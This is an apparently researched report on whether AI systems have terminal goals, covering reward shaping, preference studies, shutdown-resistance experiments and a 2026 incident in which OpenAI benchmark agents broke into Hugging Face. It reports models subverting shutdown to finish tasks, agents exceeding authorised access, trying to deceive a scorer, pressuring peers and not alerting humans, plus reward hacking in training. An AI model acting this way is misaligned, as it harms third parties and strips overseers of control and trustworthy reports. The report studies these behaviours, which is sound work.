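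They also describe how treating means as ends could make a system avoid being switched off even when the person's goal is for it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are valuable because they lead to that goal, but a proxy that conflates value with reward gives points for the steps themselves. The system can collect those points only while it is running, so it has a reason to keep preparing to shut down without ever shutting down.

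### Rewarding progress safely

Klassen explains the standard solution with a simplified version of the bicycle problem. The bicycle moves along a line of positions, losing 1 point for each step and earning 100 for reaching the goal. A designer then adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each lap back and forth earns 1 point, and a bicycle that repeats this forever will earn more than one that reaches the goal.

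The solution is to subtract 3 points for every step away from the goal. Going back and forth then loses 2 points per lap, as it did before the designer added anything, while a step forward still earns points immediately.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in general form. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the true reward plus a bonus:

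$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 if later rewards count for less. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and gives it back at the next step. Over an endless run, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The bonuses therefore add the same total to every way of behaving, and the best behaviour stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by pointing out that some steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, although no agent can raise its total bonus by looping.

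Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing about the task's rewards or how its states connect, only transition bonuses of this form are sure to preserve the best behaviour. The exceptions are trivial changes such as rescaling the reward.

In the three-state example, the value function kept the agent at the means forever when used as a reward, but it is safe when used as a potential. With no discounting, this potential gives the agent an average of 0.97 points whenever it chooses to move, 0 for staying in the common state and −1 for staying at the means. The right choice now brings an immediate reward in every state, and the long-run averages are the same as without shaping. Klassen accordingly suggests that a good potential approximates the value function.

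One condition is that, in tasks that end, every final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Otherwise an agent could finish in a promising state and keep the bonus. The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. Learned rewards may also only approximate the safe form. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on a related reward, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The exact version preserves the best behaviour, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly in a set of test environments.

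The more serious limit is that shaping only helps an agent reach an end the designer has already specified. It can't supply a missing end, and no one can use it to correct a learned reward without already knowing which part of that reward was the means.

### A complete archive that nobody may open

Suppose the library owns a painted scroll that scholars need to study in the original. Each viewing has a 0.1% chance of ruining it, and fire and other dangers add a 0.1% chance each year. If ten scholars a year see the scroll, it will last about 91 years on average, long enough for about 909 viewings. If nobody ever unrolls it, it will last about 1,000 years.

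The library gives the archive system 1 point for each viewing. It also gives 2 points for each year the scroll stays intact, since nobody can study a ruined scroll. In an ordinary year with the reading room open, preservation accounts for only 2 of the system's 12 points, so the addition looks minor.

| Policy | Years intact | Viewings | Score with the storage reward | Score for viewings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
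| Reading room open | 91 | 909 | 1,091 | 909 |
| Scroll locked away | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

The system locks the scroll away. The points for viewings already account for the usefulness of keeping the scroll intact, because a scroll that survives longer can be viewed more times. The extra 2 points count that usefulness a second time, and the system keeps earning them even when nobody views the scroll. If the extra reward were 1 point a year, the two policies would tie, and if it were any lower, the system would leave the room open.

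Librarians could teach a system the same mistake without writing any formula. On most days no scholar comes, so the librarians sensibly prefer to keep scrolls in their cases rather than on desks. A system that learned only from those days could conclude that the librarians care about keeping scrolls in cases for its own sake. It would learn more from a day when a scholar is waiting and someone has to decide whether to open the case.

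The conflict between preservation and access is weaker for digital files, because reading a file doesn't wear it out. But each person with access might alter or delete something, so a system rewarded only for intact files still gains a little by keeping people out. It gains nothing by translating the song in the dying language or teaching anyone to understand it. The collection could score perfectly on every measure the library checks even if the people it was meant for had no access to it.

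The library could improve this arrangement by using potential-based shaping. It could credit the system when a work enters safe storage, take the credit back if the work is lost, and give lasting reward only when people use the works. The system would then get prompt feedback for careful storage but could not earn lasting reward from storage alone. However, use is hard to measure. Downloads are easy to count, but a script can download files that nobody reads, and anything the measure omits is again at risk.

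### When preservation is the point

Some people value preservation for its own sake. They are glad a scroll exists even if nobody will ever unroll it. A community might want a sacred recording kept safe and never played. For someone who really cares twice as much about a year of the scroll's survival as about one viewing, the table is correct, and locking the scroll away is the right decision.

A designer who treats storage as only a means would make the opposite error. A system that measured success only by use would let scholars wear out the scroll and might delete works that nobody was likely to request. It would have no reason to keep the sacred recording.

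Watching people store things doesn't reveal whether they value those things as a means or as an end, just as watching Alice eat vegetables doesn't reveal why she eats them. You might find out by asking whether they would keep a particular scroll if they were certain that nobody would ever look at it again. Someone who says no wants the scroll for its uses, while someone who says yes may value its existence. But such certainty is hard to imagine, and many people would keep the scroll in case the prediction was wrong.

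It is not always a mistake for a means to become an end. Marklund and colleagues mention a common explanation in evolutionary biology for why desires for food and play seem to be hardwired, although they are only indirectly related to genetic fitness. If genetic fitness is the end, people who play for fun are treating a means as an end, and few of them would want a designer to correct that. A love of archives could similarly begin with the need to look things up and continue after that need is gone.

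The library will probably have both kinds of people among its staff and donors. They can agree on many things, such as making good facsimiles so that fewer scholars need the original. They will still disagree about how often to unroll the scroll, and the weight the system gives to a year of survival will determine which side gets its way. People can object to that weight if the library sets it openly, but if the system infers it from quiet days in the reading room, nobody may notice that there was a choice.

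## Do trained AI systems have terminal goals?

The archive system has a goal by assumption. Its utility function was specified first, and the calculations about floods, wars and off switches showed what would maximise it. But developers don't write a utility function into a language model. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and it is unclear whether the result has anything that counts as a terminal goal.

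This matters because the drastic plans take a long time. To win control of its own endowment, the archive system would have to keep the same goal from drafting a memo in March to dealing with a bank in June, even while doing an unrelated job for a librarian in between. It would also have to try something else if the bank refused. A system whose goals changed with every new instruction could still do harm, but it probably wouldn't carry out a plan that began with a memo and ended with it running a state.

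### Three tests

Researchers can look for terminal goals by testing whether a system's choices are consistent. If it chooses to save a song over a scroll and the scroll over a map, it should also choose the song over the map, whichever option is listed first. Consistency is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of a goal, because a table of stored answers could pass the test perfectly without ever acting to save a song. Inconsistency doesn't rule out goals either, since people have goals and still contradict themselves.

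A harder test changes the available means of reaching a goal and checks whether the behaviour adapts. Yudkowsky's chocolate buyer passes it by ordering a chocolate pizza instead of driving to the supermarket. Someone who drove there only out of habit would have gone anyway. But this kind of experiment can distinguish only between goals that would lead to different behaviour after the change. The buyer may have wanted sugar, for example, since the pizza would provide that too.

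Researchers can also look inside a system for a representation of the goal that drives its actions. They often train a probe, a simple formula that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. To show that the representation drives the system's actions, researchers would have to alter it and find that the behaviour changes accordingly.

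### Does avoiding losses require a utility function?

Decision theorists argue that a sensible enough agent will behave like a maximiser, usually calling this a coherence argument. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds C, it should pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again but has lost three pennies, and anyone who notices can repeat the trades until it has no money left.

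An agent that avoids such losses has no cycles in its preferences. Suppose its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent. Then we can assign a number to each outcome on a finite list, with higher numbers for the outcomes it prefers. With some further conditions on how the agent treats risk, those numbers become a utility function whose expected value it maximises. So if training weeds out wasteful behaviour, it should push systems towards having such a utility function.

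The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that this conclusion rules out very little. A utility function can score whole histories of the world, so for any system, we can invent one that gives 1 to what the system actually does and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function. We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that a system maximises utility until we limit what the utility can depend on, such as the number of works preserved.

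The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues against the assumption of completeness. A librarian might have no preference between saving a song and saving a scroll, and still have none when £10 is added to the scroll. She isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, the £10 would decide it. She could lose £10 by swapping the scroll and the £10 for the song, and then the song for the scroll alone. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Nobody can then drain her savings through such trades, even though no single utility function describes her preferences.

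Both objections look broadly sound to me. With them taken into account, the coherence argument shows only that cyclic preferences harm an agent when somebody exploits them.

 Whether real systems have coherent preferences about songs and governments is something researchers have to measure.

### Measuring preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured them in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², and fitted the curves to the choices:

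$$\text{chance of picking } x = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here x and y are the two outcomes, d is the gap between their means, s is the combined spread of their curves, and Φ converts d/s into a probability. For example, if the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

In the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each answer. The fitted utilities also predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

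Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value situations as means to ends. They built 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings, and checked whether a model's ratings of the starting situations fitted the chances of reaching each ending. Larger models' ratings did, much as the value of a state depends on the rewards that follow it, but the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with their own highest utility more than 60% of the time.

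This is strong evidence that the models choose consistently, but the evidence from their internal activity is weaker. Probes could predict the utilities from that activity, and in larger models they did so almost as well as the direct fit. However, a probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

The question format may also have produced some of the coherence, because an experiment that accepts only "A" or "B" imposes the completeness that Thornley says agents don't need. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", the models chose one of those answers in 48.2% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

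Other experiments have had models make decisions, not just give opinions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose investments and found that their choices perfectly or almost perfectly satisfied transitivity and two other standard conditions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whichever task they picked. When the models chose between questions taken mostly from Quora, the more capable ones had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67.

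Part of that trend may arise because some weaker models strongly favoured option A or option B whatever it contained, which creates cycles in their preferences. Without those models, the correlation for the Quora questions was still −0.60, but for a set of occupational tasks it was only −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues keep the biased models in their main results because choosing by position is also incoherent. That is reasonable, but a model could become more coherent by losing this bias without acquiring a goal.

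### Choosing and trying

People usually work for what they want, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

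This changes the means while keeping the outcome the same. The model could get its preferred outcome in the forced choice by answering "A", but in the competition it had to write a better essay. The table gives the results for each contrast, excluding ties. There were 28 combinations of model and task.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Combinations with a clear effect |
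|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |

The models could write better when asked to, but they didn't when a sponsor promised an outcome they had ranked highly. They may have ignored the imaginary sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman offer some evidence against this, because a promise to fund something harmful made the writing worse. It won only 40.5% of comparisons with writing produced without a sponsor. However, developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the drop in quality may be a separate learned reaction.

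Preferences may still affect behaviour. Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models also started the tasks they chose. But picking the more attractive of two tasks takes no planning. The archive system's campaign for an endowment would need years of effort towards an outcome no single answer could achieve, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of even slightly greater effort over one page.

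### What training leaves behind

Another argument for expecting trained systems to have goals is based on the training process. Reinforcement learning keeps changes that raise the score. A system that works out how to get a high score in each new situation should outperform one that relies on a collection of habits. Long training on varied tasks might therefore favour systems that pursue the score.

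*Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* reports Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target. Reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. When the archive system copies a file and the checker gives it a point, training strengthens the processing behind the copying, which may have been about files rather than points. Selecting systems for high reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. Once training stops, the system continues to choose actions but receives no more reward.

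Turner's argument shows that we can't infer a system's goal from its reward function, but it doesn't rule out a system that pursues reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument is also harder to apply to language models than to a robot trained from scratch, because language models learn about rewards and scores before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about the score from the start.

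In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a learned aim differs from the rewarded one. The experiment showed that the agent wasn't after the coin, but not that it had a terminal goal of reaching the end, because a habit of running right would look much the same.

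The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that a realistic AI will have "grown all sorts of strange goals" and that its terminal goals are unlikely to be very similar to ours. Language models do have some odd preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended either preference.

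Wang and colleagues found milder examples. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than when it was creative, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Models also disliked work in real estate. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and other things being equal, a model would pick a different question about 86% of the time. Training on human approval could have produced this last preference, since people tend to give lower ratings to answers they don't want to hear. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the models from before that training.

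These findings support the claim that training produces preferences nobody chose, but they don't show that it produces strange terminal goals that a system would reorganise the world to satisfy. A model's preference for writing metaphors over converting temperatures isn't evidence that it cares how many metaphors exist.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. A model may fail because it consistently does the wrong thing, or because it does something different each time. They split its error accordingly:

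$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose two archive systems each judge whether ten old recordings are genuine. One makes the same three mistakes every time, and the other has a 30% chance of being wrong about each recording, so both are wrong 30% of the time. If a mistake counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the first system's error-incoherence is 0% because its answers never vary. The second has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21 on each recording, so its error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%.

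Hägele and colleagues gave exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance, meaning inconsistency between answers to the same question. Even on the same question, runs with more reasoning than usual had much more incoherent errors than shorter runs, although they were about as accurate, so the pattern was not only due to harder questions taking longer.

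Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

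Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements are more convincing than this inference. A student who cares only about passing an exam may still guess differently on different days at a question she can't answer. Similarly, an AI system's errors can be scattered because it is bad at finding ways to reach a goal, so we can't tell from scattered errors alone whether it has a terminal goal.

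The tasks also had clear right answers and, the researchers believe, no serious fault in their objectives. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would account for most of the remaining error as systems improve and their other errors shrink. An archive system told to minimise the number of works lost would have a badly specified objective, and as it improved it could become very reliable at preventing people from writing.

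Engineers can also reduce variance. Averaging several answers to the same question cut it in proportion to the number of answers. The archive system could make ten transcriptions of a damaged recording and compare them, but it couldn't use this method for an action it takes only once, such as sending a memo to the finance minister.

### Many values instead of one

Heylighen argues that it is a mistake to expect a single goal, because an intelligent system needs many values, and which of them matters most depends on the situation. He draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that achieving a goal in the real world means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. Animals evolved separate signals for this, such as a bitter taste that makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them. Similarly, a shopper weighs price, safety, reliability and looks without a fixed rule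 for trading one off against another.

Heylighen thinks language models absorb such values from human writing but take their goals from the user's prompt. They have no drive of their own to survive or compete, because they never had to keep themselves alive.

But a system can have a reason to stay switched on without such a drive, as the chess program does. A goal from a prompt could give it that reason for as long as it is working on the task.

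Having many values doesn't guarantee restraint either. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that an AI with a mixture of goals would build factories and other infrastructure because at least one of those goals would probably benefit. Whether it went ahead would depend on its other goals. In the village example, giving new songs only a tenth of their proper weight was enough to leave the villagers better off than when they started. Heylighen's argument is more reassuring if the values that models absorb include a reasonable amount of concern for people. That seems likely for systems trained on human writing, but the numbers for GPT-4o show that the weights can be badly off.

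Later training could also change the mixture. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, agree that language models don't look like maximisers, and think this is because they imitate people. But they point out that developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, which may make the models less like people. Similar training produced game-playing programs that use strange strategies. One commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* has the impression that OpenAI's o3 came closer than earlier systems to wanting to maximise the degree to which it had solved "the task", though only in certain kinds of coding. That would be the kind of change Salib and Goldstein describe.

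### What the archive system would do

These views lead to different predictions about the archive system, and the library could check some of them before giving it any power.

| What the library does | Steady pursuit | Dependence on the prompt | Erratic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the order | The plan hardly changes | The plan follows the new wording | The plan changes from run to run anyway |
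| Blocks one route, such as rented computers | The system finds another | The system stops or asks, unless the prompt tells it to persist | Sometimes it stops and sometimes it tries something odd |
| Gives it an unrelated job | It keeps working towards preservation where it can | It drops preservation | It may lose track of both jobs |
| Repeats the same case 30 times | The same harmful step keeps appearing | The same prompt mostly gives the same step | Harm appears in a few runs, in different forms |

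If the system pursues preservation steadily, a library that catches it copying itself to rented computers should expect it to try other methods too. An erratic system might look after the collection well for months and then delete part of it during a long repair job, for no reason anyone could find. In that case, backups and limits on what it can delete would help more than a better-worded goal.

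The evidence from these experiments best fits the view that the language models' goals depend largely on the prompt, along with some trained preferences and considerable inconsistency on long tasks. A direct plea for effort changed the models' behavior, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly did not. Still, a prompt can stay in place for a long time. If a librarian tells a system to preserve the collection whatever it takes, and leaves it running for a year with that instruction at the top of every task, it could behave much like a system with a terminal goal throughout that year.

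## Have AI systems taken drastic steps for narrow goals?

AI systems have taken drastic steps for a narrow goal at least once on a large scale. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents computer-security puzzles to solve, and its instructions didn't permit an attack on another company. Researchers have also tested for smaller versions of this behaviour in controlled experiments, such as whether a language model will interfere with its own shutdown to finish a quiz.

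Such behaviour is harder to explain than to record. Suppose a librarian asks the archive system to copy a folder of recordings, one of which is missing, and the system takes the missing one from a university's locked server. It may have done so to complete the folder, making the break-in a means to the assigned goal. Its goal may instead have been to earn the point that the automatic checker gives for each file, in which case a convincing fake would have worked just as well. Or it may have misunderstood which servers it was allowed to use.

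The library could find out by changing one thing at a time. A clear rule about servers should stop a confused system. If the recording turned out not to exist, a system whose goal was a complete folder would have no reason to break in anywhere else, but a system whose goal was the point might look for a way to fool the checker.

### Finishing the quiz

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple questions to answer on a computer. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next question would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports the results for thirteen models across more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted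 the shutdown to finish the questions.

The models behaved very differently from one another. Small changes to the prompt also affected their behavior, including how strongly and clearly it told them to allow the shutdown and where that instruction appeared. Developers often put standing rules in a system prompt, which comes before the user's request, but the models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction there than in the user's message. This is odd on any explanation, but especially if the models were protecting their own existence, since the position of the instruction has no bearing on that.

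*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a short write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a less alarming explanation of the resistance to shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting.

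The original instructions may have been clearer than the word "ambiguity" suggests. A student who has been told to hand in her paper when the bell rings knows what to do, even if she has two questions left. One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests instead that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but doesn't find this reason strong enough to override an explicit instruction. This explanation and ambiguity both predict that a clear order of priority will end the resistance, so the DeepMind result doesn't show which is right.

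Another commenter in the same discussion separates a narrow form of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow form, a model has a reason to prevent shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task. The general form is a tendency, left over from training, to continue whatever the model is doing. The quiz is good evidence for the narrow form, since it shows the chess program's reasoning from earlier in this report in a working system, but it is poor evidence for the general form. A weak general tendency might exist and give way to clear instructions. To find it, researchers would have to remove the task and see whether the model still interfered with shutdown.

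A narrow goal is enough to cause trouble. If a librarian tells a system to finish scanning a collection "whatever it takes", she has unintentionally ranked the scanning above people's ability to shut the system down, and nobody may notice until someone tries to do so.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that some future systems will probably do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The experiments support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second. The paper points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might count against widespread resistance. The companies have since replaced several of these models, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

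### Losing the balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models are prone to runaway optimisation, an old worry about reinforcement learning in which a system, like the paperclip maximiser, never has enough. They gave models simple text readings over many steps and asked them to keep things in balance. In one benchmark, the model had to use a resource without exhausting it. In two others, it had to keep one measure, or several, close to a target, where too much is as bad as too little. In the fourth, it had to divide its effort between goals with diminishing returns.

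The models often began well and then went wrong. *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same benchmarks, reports that models usually did not recover once they flipped into the faulty pattern. A later post, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, reports that models that should have been balancing several objectives occasionally started pushing one of them without limit. The first post suggests that language models look bounded only on the surface, and that their underlying mechanisms still tend towards a single unbounded objective.

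This behaviour resembles the paperclip maximiser's, except that it scores poorly on the system's own objective. Suppose the archive system has 20 hours to divide between recording songs and repairing old recordings, and its score is ln a + ln b, as in the village example. Spending ten hours on each gives 4.61, while spending nineteen on recording and one on repair gives 2.94. A maximiser would therefore split the hours evenly, and a system that spends nearly all of them on recording is failing by the standard it was given. Likewise, pushing a store's humidity far past its target doesn't maximise anything the task rewards.

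None of the three explanations from the beginning fits this well. The model may have drifted towards some other objective, as the post proposes. It may also have started repeating itself, since a language model predicts what comes next from the preceding text, which by then contains dozens of its own moves. Swapping the names of the two goals halfway through a run would help distinguish these possibilities. A model that was repeating itself would probably keep making the same move, while one pursuing a goal should follow that goal to its new name. Until someone runs this test, the BioBlue results are a good reason to test systems over long runs, but weak evidence that the systems are trying to maximize anything.

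### The Hugging Face incident

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was a running copy of a language model with a computer to work on. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

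OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness didn't lead to the flag. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. On July 8, an agent with one of these tasks discovered that it could leave notes for other agents on a shared server that supplied software packages, and it used its first note to ask for ideas.

Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reading what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Within hours of the first note, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They didn't simply submit the flag, because they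 had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained it.

There was no such check. As far as METR could tell, any of the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag on the first evening. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive a scorer they had wrongly inferred from a paper.

As part of this effort, agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of earlier test runs that could reveal how the scorer worked. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, they reached parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

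The roughly 700 attackers were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched. But METR counted 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public but was running here without its usual safeguards.

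The weak archive system described earlier left its off switch alone because watchful operators would probably have caught it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run that was already using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

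### What were the agents after?

METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers that the agents could share | 66 |
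| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's reading seems better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

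On either reading, the agents were pursuing a score. OpenAI wanted to measure whether its models could exploit particular weaknesses. When a weakness could not be exploited, breaking into Hugging Face could only help an agent appear to have exploited it. Discussion on the agents' message board was strongly linked to impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents stuck on impossible tasks also worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so the figure doesn't isolate a motive. Still, we would expect this pattern from a system that pursues the checker's point when the task itself can't be done.

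METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew the activity was unintended, and found that they often did. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Before the investigation, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models might not have considered their work cheating, but the agents' reasoning contradicts this.

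A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another went on using stolen access but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When a third suggested emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset, a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent. An agent that cared only about its test score would have sent the email if it improved the odds at all, and one with a firm grasp of the rules wouldn't have taken part in the break-in. The agents seem to have had some scruples, but these rarely outweighed the chance of a pass and the example of hundreds of other agents.

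The agents also didn't tell anyone. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no obvious way to do it.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Many of these agents took risks that could end their own runs, even though self-preservation is the best-known item on Bostrom's list of convergent goals. Experiments on the scorer or the target program could crash an agent's computer or make its task impossible to complete. The agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, often agents with little of their budget left, and sometimes pressured those that were reluctant.

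Bostrom's exception for software applies here, since an agent with many near-duplicates loses little when one copy stops. But the assigned goal doesn't explain the sacrifices. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its task, and an experiment that would end its run would raise the chances of 300 others by a tenth of a percentage point each. The agent would give up 0.02 of an expected pass and the others would gain 0.3 in total, so the sacrifice makes sense only if the agent counts their results too. Agents that volunteered acted more as if they did, though some had first decided that they had little chance of passing. One with a large remaining budget reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

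Other agents made the same calculation and decided not to act. As its deadline approached, the agent that first proposed one of these experiments estimated that the step it was considering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting. This real system made the same comparison as the hypothetical archive system did about its off switch, but on a smaller question.

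OpenAI has a partial explanation for the cooperation. It trains models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool because this helps them finish tasks, and it believes the habit spread to unofficial channels. If so, the agents treated a means as an end, much as Marklund and colleagues describe, since some cooperated even when this hurt their work on their own tasks.

### Shortcuts that paid off in training

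OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model and found the same habits forming earlier. In May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set the post's "updated" time to a particular value, but the site had no way to do this. The agent gained far more control over the machine than its task called for, changed the time, and received a positive reward.

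Training rewarded whatever had produced the right timestamp, as Turner's argument about reward would predict, although nobody at OpenAI wanted to teach a model to take over a machine to correct one. OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the research model, and that unauthorised probing of the environment increased over the one run where it measured this.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a deliberate test of the same process. The experiment trained language models with reinforcement learning in four games, each with a built-in flaw, such as a proxy measure or a reward the model could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. This controlled experiment is better evidence than OpenAI's review that training can produce the behaviour, while the review shows it happening by accident in a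 system people were using for real work.

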